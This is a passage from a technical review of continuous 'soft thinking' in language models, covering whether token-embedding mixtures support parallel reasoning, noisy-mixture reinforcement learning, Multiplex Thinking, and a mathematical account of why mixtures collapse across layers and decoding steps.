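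Still, a hidden state that looks like the top token's under the logit lens may not function like it. If QwQ-32B treated an equal mixture as its top token, its accuracy should be close to that of greedy decoding. But equal weights on three tokens lowered its accuracy on MATH500 by about three points and made its reasoning 25% longer, and with equal weights on five tokens it lost most of its accuracy on AIME 2024. The extra tokens clearly did harm, so these results show that the model failed to use the alternatives, but not that it removed them cleanly.

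Both explanations therefore seem to hold, but at different steps. At most steps, one token has nearly all the probability, so the mixture is almost an ordinary token. At the rarer steps where the probability is substantially split among tokens, the model usually continues from the top token.

### What the alternatives are

Even perfectly preserving a mixture would help little if its tokens did not represent different ways to solve the problem. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues listed the top three predictions at the steps where the mixture made the most and the least difference. Many of these mixtures combined formatting characters, punctuation marks or prepositions. As they point out, a mixture of "(" and "{" expresses uncertainty about notation, so the two symbols do not represent separate lines of reasoning.

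In the town example, the model was also split between words that mean nearly the same thing. After "so I", it gave "need" a probability of 0.518 and "have" 0.458, leading to "need to" or "have to". Later alternatives included "figure" where the transcript has "solve", and "items" where it has "things". Dropping "items" loses nothing the model needs for the answer. High entropy is therefore a poor sign that a model has reached a decision where both options are worth exploring.

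Rizvi-Martel and colleagues suggest that useful parallel exploration would need to combine whole strategies. A strategy usually takes many tokens to state. Two different plans might both begin with "First", so the mixture at that step would not distinguish them. An even mixture might also come from two wordings of the same plan that begin with different tokens.

The listed steps come from only five problems, so they cannot show how often a mixture contains a real choice. Sometimes one token does settle the method, as when a model solving an equation has to write either "factor" or "substitute". Those are the steps where parallel exploration could help. They resemble the steps Wu and colleagues selected for their layer experiment, in which the two tokens led to different continuations and the one with less weight faded.

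## The case that mixtures help for reasons other than parallel reasoning

A model that continues only from the most probable token in a mixture could still benefit from mixtures, for at least three reasons. Random changes to the mixing weights might make repeated runs follow different reasoning paths. The tokens with less weight might add useful information even though the model never continues from them. Training on mixtures might produce a better model than training on ordinary tokens, whichever kind of input the model receives afterwards.

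A higher score alone does not favour parallel reasoning over these explanations. One way to tell them apart is to compare accuracy in a single attempt (pass@1) with the share of problems solved at least once in *k* attempts (pass@*k*). Exploring several lines of reasoning within one run should raise pass@1. If only pass@32 rises, the gain more likely comes from greater variety between runs. Another test is to give the model a single token plus random noise. If that works as well as a mixture, the gain did not come from a second token.

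### Random mixing weights

Soft Thinking produces the same mixtures every time it runs on the same question. Wu and colleagues designed Stochastic Soft Thinking to restore the variety of ordinary sampling and so break the greedy feedback loop. It draws the mixing weights at random at every step. They wanted weights that add up to 1, reflect the model's original probabilities without bias, and leave more than one token in the mixture.

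They obtain such weights with the Gumbel-Softmax trick. If πᵢ is the model's probability for token *i*, the token's weight in the mixture is

*y*ᵢ = exp((*g*ᵢ + log πᵢ)/τ) / Σₖ exp((*g*ₖ + log πₖ)/τ).

Each *g*ᵢ is a random number from the Gumbel distribution. A program can produce one by drawing a number *u* evenly between 0 and 1 and computing −log(−log *u*). The temperature τ controls how evenly the formula spreads the weight. One draw for three tokens might look like this:

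| | add | multiply | divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability πᵢ | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| log πᵢ | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise *g*ᵢ | 0.20 | 1.10 | −0.30 |
| Sum | −0.31 | −0.10 | −2.60 |
| Weight at τ = 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Weight at τ = 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.00 |

In this draw, the noise gives "multiply" a larger weight than "add". Over many draws, each token gets the largest weight exactly as often as its probability implies, which is 30% of the time for "multiply" at any τ. A model that continues only from the token with the largest weight would therefore choose between continuations as ordinary sampling does. For such a model, Gumbel noise removes the greediness of Soft Thinking but offers no advantage over ordinary tokens.

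Wu and colleagues also tried drawing the weights from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces sets of weights that add up to 1. Its parameters are the model's probabilities multiplied by a factor γ. A small γ puts nearly all the weight on one token, while a large γ keeps the weights close to the original probabilities. In Wu and colleagues' measurements, no value of γ produced weights with both high entropy and high divergence from the original probabilities, whereas Gumbel noise did.

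The Dirichlet method is also greedier than ordinary sampling. With two tokens at probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and γ = 4, the value Wu and colleagues chose, the second token gets the larger weight in about 18% of draws, while ordinary sampling would pick it in 30%. If models follow the heaviest token, this would help explain why Dirichlet sampling scored lower. The table shows average accuracy in percent over eight benchmarks.

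| Model | Ordinary tokens, sampled | Mixtures, no noise | Mixtures, Dirichlet | Mixtures, Gumbel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 78.50 | 71.50 | 78.36 | 79.55 |
| QwQ-32B | 82.35 | 80.06 | 81.39 | 83.04 |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 82.99 | 79.21 | 83.12 | 83.41 |

Adding Gumbel noise raised the DeepSeek model's average by 8.05 points over plain mixtures. Of that gain, 7.00 points only brought the model back to the level of ordinary sampling, which we would expect if it follows one path and had only lacked randomness. Randomness cannot explain the other 1.05 points, because ordinary sampling is random too.

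That remainder is uncertain. The DeepSeek model gained only 0.26 points over ordinary sampling on the three competition sets, where Wu and colleagues averaged 32 runs. It gained 1.52 points on the other five benchmarks, where they did not average repeated runs. The other two models gained more than a point on the competition sets. Their overall gains may be larger than reported, since their eight individual scores average 83.63 and 84.62 rather than the listed 83.04 and 83.41. But Wu and colleagues picked τ from seven values and γ from ten, and they mention no similar search for the ordinary baseline.

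Independent tests conflict on whether there is any gain. *SofT-GRPO* (Zheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested Gumbel mixtures at τ = 0.5 on three untrained models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with 32 runs on each of five mathematics benchmarks. The mixtures scored 0.2 to 1.8 points below ordinary tokens on all three models. *Multiplex Thinking* (Tang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) found that the same method beat ordinary tokens by 4.5 points on a 7-billion-parameter model. However, it stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, which favors methods that shorten reasoning.

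### Small amounts of extra information

Wu and colleagues attribute the gains over ordinary sampling to the richer information in a mixture, which they say helps even without parallel reasoning. For example, a little weight on "multiply" could let later steps reflect the model's uncertainty about "add" without starting a second calculation. Their accuracy scores fit this explanation and parallel reasoning equally well. Their evidence against parallel reasoning comes instead from experiments on the model's outputs and layers.

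Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Text Generation Beyond Discrete Token Sampling*, sample a token as usual and then mix other tokens' embeddings with its own. Their method, Mixture of Inputs, gives token *i* the weight *w*ᵢ = (*Hp*ᵢ + (β + 1 − *H*)*y*ᵢ)/(β + 1), where *p*ᵢ is the token's probability, *y*ᵢ is 1 for the sampled token and 0 for the rest, *H* is the entropy divided by its largest possible value, and β is a setting. That division makes *H* small. With a vocabulary of 152,000 tokens and probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, *H* is about 0.05, so if the less likely token is sampled and β is 1, that token gets 98% of the weight. Across four models and four benchmarks, the method scored 1.8 points higher on average than ordinary sampling. QwQ-32B averaged 72.86% with ordinary sampling, 74.15% with Mixture of Inputs, and 60.96% with a plain mixture that left out the sampled token. On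 two of the benchmarks, the comparison favours the new method, because the paper reports the best of 72 settings for it and the best of 12 for ordinary sampling. Any real gain is unlikely to come from a second line of reasoning with 2% of the weight. Random noise of the same size might have helped just as much, but the paper does not include it as a baseline.

CoTS, the method of Yu and colleagues, also dilutes the mixture with a sampled token, while SeLaR mixes only at steps where the model's entropy is high. When Yu and colleagues let the mixture's weight rise above one half at steps where the top two tokens were close in probability, the average score of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 81.48% to 78.51%. If the gain came from parallel reasoning, giving the alternatives more weight at these steps should have helped.

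Other results from Yu and colleagues show that mixtures do not always behave like greedy decoding. Qwen3.5-9B averaged 62.22% with greedy decoding and 78.04% with Soft Thinking. But the Soft Thinking runs included Cold Stop, which can get a run out of a loop that greedy decoding would stay in. Running greedy decoding with Cold Stop would show how much of the difference comes from the mixtures.

### Reinforcement learning on noisy mixtures

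In reinforcement learning, a model attempts each problem several times, and training then makes the choices in successful attempts more probable. This requires the probability of each choice, which the softmax gives for ordinary tokens. Soft Thinking makes no random choices while it reasons, so its reasoning is the same in every attempt and training has no choices to make more probable.

Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, solve this by adding random noise to the mixture itself. If ẽ is the mixture, the model receives

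*x* = ẽ + σε,

where ε is a vector of independent draws from a normal distribution and σ sets the size of the noise. The log-probability of having drawn *x* is then

log P(*x*) = −|*x* − ẽ|²/(2σ²) + constant.

In the toy vocabulary, the 70/30 mixture of "add" and "multiply" lies at (2.8, 0.6). If noise with σ = 0.5 moves it to (3.0, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.05, so the first term is −0.1. If the attempt leads to a correct answer, training moves the mixture towards (3.0, 0.5), which it can reach by raising the weight of "add" to 0.75.

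The method adds very little computation to ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no written solutions. Butt and colleagues used it to train reasoning of up to 512 steps, far longer than Coconut's handful of thoughts. They trained three versions of each model, one with ordinary sampled tokens, one with noisy mixtures, and one with what they call fuzzy tokens. A fuzzy token is the embedding of the most probable token plus the same kind of noise. Because it contains no second token, it provides a control that most studies of mixtures lack.

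They then tested every model with ordinary tokens, mixtures and fuzzy tokens. The table shows percent accuracy on MATH-500 when the models wrote ordinary tokens at test time. Pass@1 uses greedy decoding, and pass@32 uses sampling at a temperature of 1.

| Model and training data | pass@1: ordinary | pass@1: fuzzy | pass@1: mixture | pass@32: ordinary | pass@32: fuzzy | pass@32: mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
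| Llama 3B, GSM8K | 34.6 | 42.6 | 43.5 | 72.4 | 83.2 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3B, MATH | 49.1 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 78.7 | 81.5 | 82.2 |
| Llama 3B, DeepScaleR | 49.6 | 46.5 | 44.7 | 78.1 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Llama 8B, GSM8K | 20.2 | 44.6 | 44.7 | 45.4 | 83.1 | 83.9 |
| Qwen 3B, MATH | 59.0 | 58.1 | 54.7 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 84.4 |

Butt and colleagues describe pass@1 as broadly comparable across the three kinds of training. That description fits fuzzy tokens, but it overstates how well mixtures did on this test. When the training data were similar in difficulty to the test (MATH and DeepScaleR), models trained on mixtures scored 4 to 5 points lower than models trained on ordinary tokens. At pass@32, both mixtures and fuzzy tokens scored higher than ordinary tokens in every row.

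Models trained with mixtures have higher pass@32 scores mostly because they keep diversity that ordinary training removes. Before any training, the 3-billion-parameter Llama model already solved 82.0% of the problems at least once in 32 attempts. Training on MATH with ordinary tokens lowered this to 78.7%, while training with mixtures left it at 82.2%. Ordinary training also made the Llama models much more certain of their next tokens during sampling, while training with noise kept their entropy close to its original level.

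The most striking figures in the table also come from noise preventing damage. Training the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on grade-school problems with ordinary tokens cut its MATH-500 score from 44.4% to 20.2%. Training with mixtures hardly changed its pass@1 score, which ended at 44.7%, although Butt and colleagues call this better generalisation. The model also did not improve on the grade-school problems, scoring 82.6% both before and after training. The smaller Llama model is a better example of useful learning, since training on mixtures raised its GSM8K score from 71.4% to 77.2% and slightly raised its pass@32.

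Fuzzy tokens did about as well as mixtures, so parallel reasoning cannot be the main source of these benefits. A more plausible source is regularisation, which is anything in training that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. The mathematics also gives a reason to expect fuzzy tokens to have a mild effect. When one token has all the weight, small changes in the model's scores do not change the input. At most steps, the formula for log P(*x*) therefore provides almost no training signal about the reasoning, and the model mainly learns to produce better answers after noisy reasoning.

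Training with mixtures or fuzzy tokens and then using ordinary tokens at test time worked best. After training on GSM8K with mixtures, the smaller Llama model reached 84.8% on MATH-500 at pass@32 with ordinary tokens, compared with 79.6% with noisy mixtures. A model reading ordinary tokens receives no mixtures, so it cannot be using them to explore several paths. Butt and colleagues also found no benefit from giving mixtures to models trained on ordinary tokens. *Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) likewise uses mixtures to widen exploration during training and ordinary tokens afterwards.

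Zheng and colleagues argue that adding noise to the mixture makes poor use of the reward. Many sets of probabilities give the same mixture, and most noisy inputs do not match any mixture of a few tokens, so training cannot assign credit to individual token probabilities. Their method, SofT-GRPO, instead adds Gumbel noise to the log-probabilities and treats each token's noisy value *g*′ᵢ = log *p*ᵢ + *g*ᵢ as the model's choice. The log-probability of that choice, Σᵢ[−(*g*′ᵢ − log *p*ᵢ) − exp(−(*g*′ᵢ − log *p*ᵢ))], depends directly on the token probabilities. Averaged over three models, SofT-GRPO beat the same training with ordinary tokens by 0.13 points at pass@1 and 2.19 points at pass@32. Zheng and colleagues suggest that it helps to adjust the probabilities of several tokens at each step instead of one, a training benefit that does not require the model to follow several paths. The mixtures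 were very uneven because the method uses τ = 0.1, and training collapsed at 0.25. One trained model put high weight on both "Yeah" and "No", which Zheng and colleagues take as a sign that it kept several branches open. These weights show that both words were probable, but they don't establish that the model went on to reason from both.

### Several samples in one input

Tang and colleagues avoid artificial noise altogether. At each step their method, Multiplex Thinking, draws *K* tokens independently from the model's probabilities and merges their embeddings into one input. Gozeten and colleagues analyse the same construction in theory. With *K* = 3, two draws of "add" and one of "multiply" give

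⅔ × (4, 0) + ⅓ × (0, 2) = (2.67, 0.67).

When the model is certain, all three draws usually agree and the input is an ordinary token. Tang and colleagues tried both this plain average and a version that weights the sampled tokens by their probabilities. The two performed about equally well, and most of the reported results use the weighted version.

Because the draws are independent, the probability of an input is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For the draws above it is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.147. For a whole line of reasoning, the log-probability is

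log P = Σᵢ Σⱼ log P(*k*ᵢⱼ | question, earlier inputs),

where *k*ᵢⱼ is the *j*-th token drawn at step *i*. Reinforcement learning can use this number directly. Drawing more tokens takes no extra forward passes, since all of them come from the same probabilities.

Tang and colleagues argue that drawing *K* tokens independently widens exploration, because the entropy of *K* draws is *K* times the entropy of one. They describe the result as a superposition of *K* paths. The calculation is correct, but it measures how varied the model's inputs could be, not how differently the model would respond to them. If the model continues from the token with the largest weight alone, most of the added entropy has no effect.

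They trained two DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for 300 steps and tested them on six mathematics benchmarks. The table gives the larger model's average pass@1 in percent.

| Input during reasoning | Before reinforcement learning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tokens | 35.8 | 37.7 |
| Multiplex Thinking, *K* = 3 | 40.5 | 41.6 |
| Stochastic Soft Thinking | 40.3 | not trained |

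Multiplex Thinking had the highest pass@1 in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. After training, its lead over ordinary tokens was 3.8 points for the larger model and 0.9 points for the smaller one. Tang and colleagues suggest that larger models can better separate the paths that share an input, but they did not test this. The larger model was already 4.7 points ahead before training, and reinforcement learning then helped ordinary tokens slightly more, so training does not explain the larger model's lead.

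A simpler explanation is the response limit of 4,096 tokens. With ordinary tokens, the untrained larger model solved 15.7% of the AIME 2024 problems. Zheng and colleagues measured 55.7% for the same model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, so the shorter limit must have cut off many solutions before they reached an answer. Multiplex Thinking produced shorter reasoning, which would let more runs finish. When Tang and colleagues raised the limit for ordinary-token reasoning by 1,024 tokens, its average rose from 35.8% to 39.6%, close to the 40.5% of untrained Multiplex Thinking. They take this as evidence that each merged input carries more information than an ordinary token. It could also mean that merging removes wordy digressions, as greedy decoding does.

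Merging can make a model greedier. Suppose again that the model follows only the heaviest token, and that "add" has a probability of 0.7 and "multiply" 0.3. With three draws and a plain average, "multiply" is heaviest in 22% of inputs, compared with 30% for a single draw. In the weighted version it is heaviest only when all three draws are "multiply", which happens 2.7% of the time. This resembles sampling at a lower temperature, which can change accuracy a great deal. In the tests of Butt and colleagues, the untrained 3-billion-parameter Llama model scored 71.4% on GSM8K with greedy decoding but 45.0% when it sampled at a temperature of 1, the temperature that Tang and colleagues used in training. Comparing merging with ordinary tokens sampled at several lower temperatures, with a token limit high enough for the model to finish its answers, would show whether merging adds anything beyond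 this effect.

Greater greediness explains the results over many attempts less well, since greedier runs should differ less from one another and so solve fewer problems between them. On AIME 2025, the larger model reached about 55% at pass@1024 with Multiplex Thinking, while ordinary reinforcement learning levelled off near 40%, a difference of four or five problems out of 30. Multiplex training also preserved more of the model's entropy, which fell by about 6% with *K* = 3 and by 9.4% with ordinary tokens. These figures suggest better exploration during training, but the response limit may also have affected pass@1024, since a run that reaches the limit before finishing cannot count as a success.

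Neither result shows that the model extends several paths within a run. Varying *K* did not settle the question, because most of the gain appeared at *K* = 2 and the difference between 3 and 6 was small. Tang and colleagues attribute this to a few draws already covering the most important paths, but a model that follows one path would also gain little from further draws. In their example solution, many of the merged tokens differ only in wording, such as "ways" and "arrangements", as in Soft Thinking's mixtures.

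### Mixtures in supervised training only

*Soft Teacher Forcing* (Fahes, Schmid and Arnab, 2026) uses mixtures during training to improve ordinary written reasoning. In standard supervised training, the model receives the correct earlier tokens of a solution and learns to predict the next one. This method blends each correct input token with a mixture of the model's own predictions for that position, in random proportions, and leaves the training targets unchanged. GSM8K accuracy rose by 2.1 to 4.1 points across seven models of 1 to 9 billion parameters. Parallel reasoning at test time cannot explain the improvement, because the trained models write ordinary tokens. Using mixtures at test time brought no clear advantage. The trained Gemma2-2B scored 48.52% with ordinary tokens, 46.50% with half-and-half blends and 43.31% with pure mixtures. Blending only the first step gave 48.72%, a difference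 well within the variation between runs. Noise in general cannot explain the improvement either, because random noise on the embeddings during training raised Gemma2-2B's score from 44.70% to 45.55% at best, and softening the training targets lowered it. Blending the correct token with only the model's most probable prediction reached 48.35%, close to the 49.28% from the top five predictions. On GSM8K, most of the benefit therefore seems to come from training the model on inputs that contain its own likely mistakes. On the harder MATH problems, the top five predictions raised accuracy from 14.44% to 16.20%, while the single prediction lowered it to 13.76%. The other tokens may matter there, although runs with different random seeds varied by more than a point.

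## Why a mixture collapses inside the model and across steps

Mixtures can improve training or accuracy even if a model never uses more than one alternative, so those gains do not show whether a pretrained model can maintain several. In September 2026, Backour, at MIT, tested this with blends of words whose answers are known and different. The paper traces the collapse of mixtures to the transformer architecture, training, and the loop that feeds each output back as the next input.

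### A blend of blood, grass and sky

Backour averaged the embeddings of "blood", "grass" and "sky" with weights of 50%, 25% and 25%, and put the resulting vector in the blank in the question "What color is …? Answer with a single word." A model that kept these proportions would give "red" a probability of 50% and "green" and "blue" 25% each. Across six such triples and ten wordings of the question, the answer for the most heavily weighted word got an average probability of 99.5%.

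Other weights gave similar results. Across 325 combinations, Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it, two small open models from Alibaba and Google, gave almost every blend a nearly pure colour. Their answers switched from one colour to the next within a narrow range of weights.

For measurements inside the network, Backour used 1,000 questions about blends of two words, such as whether a blend of "rocket" and "turtle" is fast or slow. The questions covered seven properties, including temperature, size and hardness. Each model had to assign at least half the probability to the expected answer for each word alone, so ignorance about the individual words could not explain a wrong answer about their blend.

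Let *h*(*w*) be the hidden state that results when the first word has weight *w*, so that *h*(1) and *h*(0) belong to the two words alone. The recovered weight is

α(*w*) = ⟨*h*(*w*) − *h*(0), *h*(1) − *h*(0)⟩ / |*h*(1) − *h*(0)|²,

where ⟨ , ⟩ is the dot product. It gives the position of the blend's hidden state along the line between the two words' hidden states. Suppose *h*(0) is (0, 0), *h*(1) is (4, 0), and a blend with a weight of 0.7 produces (3.8, 1). The recovered weight is 3.8/4 = 0.95, so the network has moved the blend most of the way to the first word. The formula ignores the sideways shift of 1.

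The preservation score summarises the errors over all weights:

score = 1 − (average of |α(*w*) − *w*|)/*Z*.

The constant *Z* is set so that a network that switches abruptly from one word to the other at *w* = 0.5 scores 0, and one that preserves every weight scores 1. If the tested weights are spread evenly between 0 and 1, *Z* is 0.25, because an abrupt switch is wrong by 25 percentage points on average.

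### Trained and untrained networks

Backour compared each model with five networks that had the same architecture but random weights. The table gives the preservation score at the final layer.

| Model | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.632 | 0.818 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.506 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.332 | 0.732 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.249 | 0.730 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.130 | 0.611 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 0.475 | 0.765 |
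| Gemma-4-12B-it | 0.227 | 0.581 |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | 0.160 | 0.569 |

For Qwen3.5-4B, these scores correspond to an average error of about 7 percentage points before training and 17 after. The trained 27-billion-parameter model has an error of about 22 points, close to the 25 that an abrupt switch would give. Larger models preserve mixtures less well, which is evidence against scale solving the problem.

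Backour writes that each of the three causes can destroy a mixture on its own. This is too strong for the architecture, since even the worst untrained network was off by only about 11 points. The comparison is also limited because an untrained network has not learned that blood is red, so it has no answers to switch between. Its high score shows that the architecture does not force a sharp switch, but not that a network could answer such questions and still respond in proportion to the mixture.

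The loss can partly reverse in later layers, although the layer-by-layer pruning described by Wu and colleagues might suggest a steady decline. In Qwen3.5-4B, the score fell from 0.820 after the first layer to 0.507 a quarter of the way up and 0.332 at the end. In Gemma-4-E4B-it, it dropped to 0.385 a quarter of the way up, then recovered to 0.539 halfway up. Later layers could restore the proportions only if the information still existed somewhere, so a low score at one layer does not prove that the network has erased the weaker word.

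An earlier experiment, which did not use word blends, found the same effect of training. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) took the hidden states of two prompts after the first layer, moved in a straight line from one to the other, and recorded how the final hidden state changed. With unrelated prompts, the final state barely changed at first, then jumped, then barely changed again. In networks with random weights, the change was nearly linear. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models, up to the largest size they tested, 7 billion parameters.

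When the two prompts had similar meanings, however, one ending in "a cloud of mist" and the other in "a cloud of dust", the response of Qwen2-0.5B was nearly linear. Janiak and colleagues infer that such prompts lie in the same stable region, an area of the space where the output changes little. This may explain why Shen and colleagues found Llama-2-7B fairly linear over short stretches of text, since the drafts they blended often differed only in wording.

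Rizvi-Martel and colleagues followed the change during pretraining using Pythia-1B, an open model with published checkpoints from throughout training. They blended randomly chosen tokens in equal proportions and measured the entropy of the logit-lens predictions. In the fully trained model, the entropy dropped sharply in the last layers however many tokens they blended, while with random weights it stayed near its maximum. The final-layer entropy fell gradually over training, and they conclude that the model learns during pretraining to commit to one token.

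The timing fits, but entropy is a weaker measure than the preservation score. A network with random weights gives nearly equal probabilities to all tokens whatever it reads, and training makes its predictions more confident after ordinary tokens too. A confident prediction after a blend also may not match what either ingredient would produce. The preservation score avoids both problems because it compares each blend with its own two ingredients.

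### Averaged scores and multiplied probabilities

Suppose that better training removed all this distortion, so that the final hidden state after a blend was exactly the weighted average of the hidden states after its ingredients. The output head is linear, so the scores for the next token would be weighted averages too. The softmax, however, turns a weighted average of scores into a weighted product of probabilities. If *P*_A and *P*_B are the predictions after the two tokens alone, the prediction after the blend is

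*P*(mix)(*y*) ∝ *P*_A(*y*)^*w* · *P*_B(*y*)^(1−*w*).

This is a geometric average. To follow both lines in proportion to their weights, the model would have to produce the arithmetic average *wP*_A + (1 − *w*)*P*_B, and Soft Thinking's derivation assumes this linearity.

For example, let "add" have a weight of 0.6 and "multiply" 0.4. After "add" the model gives "8" a probability of 0.982 and "5" 0.018, and after "multiply" it gives the reverse. The arithmetic average for "8" is

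0.6 × 0.982 + 0.4 × 0.018 = 0.596,

which nearly keeps the original proportions. The geometric average starts from 0.982^0.6 × 0.018^0.4 = 0.198 for "8" and 0.018^0.6 × 0.982^0.4 = 0.089 for "5". Rescaled to add up to 1, these become 0.69 and 0.31. The majority has gained nine points in a single step, although the network treated the blend perfectly linearly.

Geometric averaging is exactly right when two sources judge the same yes-or-no question and both report log-odds twice as large as their evidence justifies, according to *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026), a paper on combining probability estimates. The log-odds of an outcome are the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and that of the alternative. This case doesn't cover "add" and "multiply", which are two ways the text could continue rather than two judgements of one fact. Only the arithmetic average gives each continuation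 its share of the probability.

Geometric averaging also cannot plausibly account for the 99.5% "red" by itself. Suppose each word alone gives its own colour a probability of 99% and each of the other two colours 0.5%. Averaging the scores with weights of a half and two quarters gives "red" only 65%. To reach 99.5%, each word alone would have to make its own colour about 25 billion times as likely as each of the others. Most of the collapse in that example must therefore happen inside the network, before the softmax.

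### The same comparison in diffusion language models

Kawamura, Kawaguchi and Liu (2026) tested directly which kind of average a real network's output resembles in *Rethinking Soft Tokens for Parallel Decoding in Diffusion Language Models*. A diffusion language model starts with a row of mask tokens, which mark blank positions, and fills in several at a time over repeated passes rather than writing from left to right. Using frozen models, the researchers replaced the mask embedding at each undecided position with a blend of that embedding and the embeddings of the three most probable tokens.

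They wrote 70 prompts with two to four blanks and two acceptable answers, such as "New York" or "San Diego". For each prompt, they ran the model on every combination of ordinary tokens and masks that the blends represented. They then combined the resulting predictions into a true weighted average and a geometric one, and used the Jensen-Shannon divergence to compare each with the model's prediction from the blends. A lower divergence means a closer match.

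| Model | Distance from the geometric average | Distance from the true average |
|---|---|---|
| Dream | 0.012 | 0.057 |
| LLaDA | 0.041 | 0.210 |
| LLaDA-1.5 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| LLaDA-2.0 mini | 0.084 | 0.220 |

All four models came closer to the geometric average. This evidence applies to Soft Thinking only by analogy, because these networks are bidirectional and the mask embedding had most of the weight in each blend. The prompts were also short and artificial. The same comparison can't be run on long texts because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of blanks.

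The geometric average can be useful when the goal is one coherent text, because it sharply lowers the probability of any word that a heavily weighted ingredient makes very unlikely. A model choosing between "New York" and "San Diego" may write "New Diego" if it fills the two blanks independently. Kawamura and colleagues found that feeding blends back into the model shifts probability towards pairs that belong together. With Dream filling four positions at a time, this raised the share of solved HumanEval programming problems from 17.68% to 32.32%. The model can achieve this gain without keeping both cities as possibilities, and the averaging tends to suppress the one with less support.

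Part of that gain came from how the embeddings were blended. Nigam, Bansal and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Interpolation*, found that the token embeddings of a small diffusion model have nearly the same length, so they lie close to the surface of a sphere and a straight-line average of two of them falls inside it. Blending along the surface instead improved the generated text. In the larger diffusion models, Kawamura and colleagues kept the plain average for the candidate tokens and used the curved path only between that average and the mask embedding. The candidates' embeddings pointed in fairly similar directions, with average cosine similarities of 0.45 to 0.75. An even blend of two vectors with equal length and a similarity of 0.5 keeps 87% of that length. This shortening makes mixtures somewhat unfamiliar to a network, but it probably doesn't explain a sharp switch between words.

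### How the weight changes from step to step

In Soft Thinking, the probabilities after one mixture become the weights of the next. To study this loop, Backour reduces the vocabulary to two tokens, A and B, and again assumes that the network treats mixtures perfectly linearly. Let *w* be the weight on A, and let *u* = 2*w* − 1, which is 1 for pure A, 0 for an even mixture and −1 for pure B.

Let Δ_A be the log-odds of A over B at the next step if the input is A alone, and Δ_B the same log-odds if the input is B alone. Two combinations of these matter:

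*L* = (Δ_A − Δ_B)/2 and *b* = (Δ_A + Δ_B)/2.

*L*, the coupling, measures how strongly the two inputs disagree about what comes next. *b*, the field, measures any preference that they share. Averaging the scores averages the log-odds as well, which gives

*w*Δ_A + (1 − *w*)Δ_B = *b* + *Lu*.

With two tokens, the softmax converts log-odds ℓ into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)), and twice that probability minus 1 equals tanh(ℓ/2). The rule for the next step is therefore

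*u*_next = tanh((*b* + *Lu*)/2).

Physicists use the same equation to describe how a magnet becomes magnetised. The "add" and "multiply" example has *L* = 4 and *b* = 0, if we count each word's favoured number as its continuation. The table shows the weight on A, in percent, starting from two different blends with *b* = 0.

| Step | *L* = 4, from 60/40 | *L* = 4, from 90/10 | *L* = 1, from 60/40 | *L* = 1, from 90/10 |
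|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 60.0 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 90.0 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 96.1 | 55.0 | 69.0 |
| 2 | 82.1 | 97.6 | 52.5 | 59.4 |
| 3 | 92.9 | 97.8 | 51.2 | 54.7 |
| 4 | 96.9 | 97.9 | 50.6 | 52.3 |

The two values of *L* lead to opposite results because tanh(*x*) is almost equal to *x* near zero, so each step multiplies a small *u* by about *L*/2. An imbalance grows if *L* is above 2 and shrinks if it is below 2. With no shared preference, *L* = 2 means that each token gives its own continuation a probability of 88% and the other's 12%. Any pair of tokens that disagrees more sharply than this amplifies the majority.

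Both outcomes lose information. With *L* = 4, blends of 60/40 and 90/10 both end up near 98/2, so the weights eventually show only which token was ahead. With *L* = 1, they eventually don't show even that, because 60/40, 90/10 and 10/90 all approach 50/50. The even blend no longer reflects how likely the model considered each token, though it may look as if both alternatives were well preserved.

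Tuning *L* to a value in between does not help, because a model would need to preserve whichever blend it had reached. At *L* ≈ 2.03, a 60/40 blend stays at 60/40, but every other blend with A ahead slowly drifts to 60/40.

In a real model *L* changes at every step, and Backour proves one theorem for *L* above the threshold of 2 and another for *L* below it. If *b* is 0 and *L* stays above some value greater than 2, the token that starts ahead stays ahead, and the imbalance ends up at least as large as it would if *L* were fixed at that value. If *L* never exceeds a maximum *L*_max below 2, each step multiplies the influence of the starting blend by at most *L*_max/2. With *L*_max = 1, less than a thousandth of that influence remains after ten steps.

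A shared preference can shift most of the weight from one option to the other. With *L* = 4 and *b* = 1, a blend with 40% on A becomes one with 55% on A in a single step. This change may be appropriate if the text so far favours A. Below the threshold, a lasting preference also keeps the blend away from 50/50, but the remaining imbalance reflects the preference and no longer the starting weights.

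### The coupling in real models

Whether the loop amplifies or washes out a blend depends on *L*. Backour measured it in Qwen3.5-4B and Gemma-4-E4B-it over 50 steps on each of the 1,000 questions. At every step, the program ran the model once with each token alone and averaged the two sets of scores outside the network. Each token's most probable successor then became one of the two tokens in the next blend. The median *L* stayed mostly above 2 in both models, and *b* was much smaller. Blends that began just above and just below 50/50 quickly moved to opposite extremes.

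The main finding here is the size of *L*. The divergence of the blends follows from it almost automatically, because the procedure left the softmax as the only thing that could distort them. *L* also largely determines the result of a second test, which Backour presents as empirical confirmation of the threshold. This test divided the recorded values of *L* by a temperature and ran the recursion from 75/25 and 25/75. The two runs moved apart when the adjusted *L* was well above 2 and merged when it was well below. This shows that the threshold still matters when *L* varies and *b* is not zero. Because the test reused the earlier measurements, it is not independent evidence that a model fed real mixtures follows the formula.

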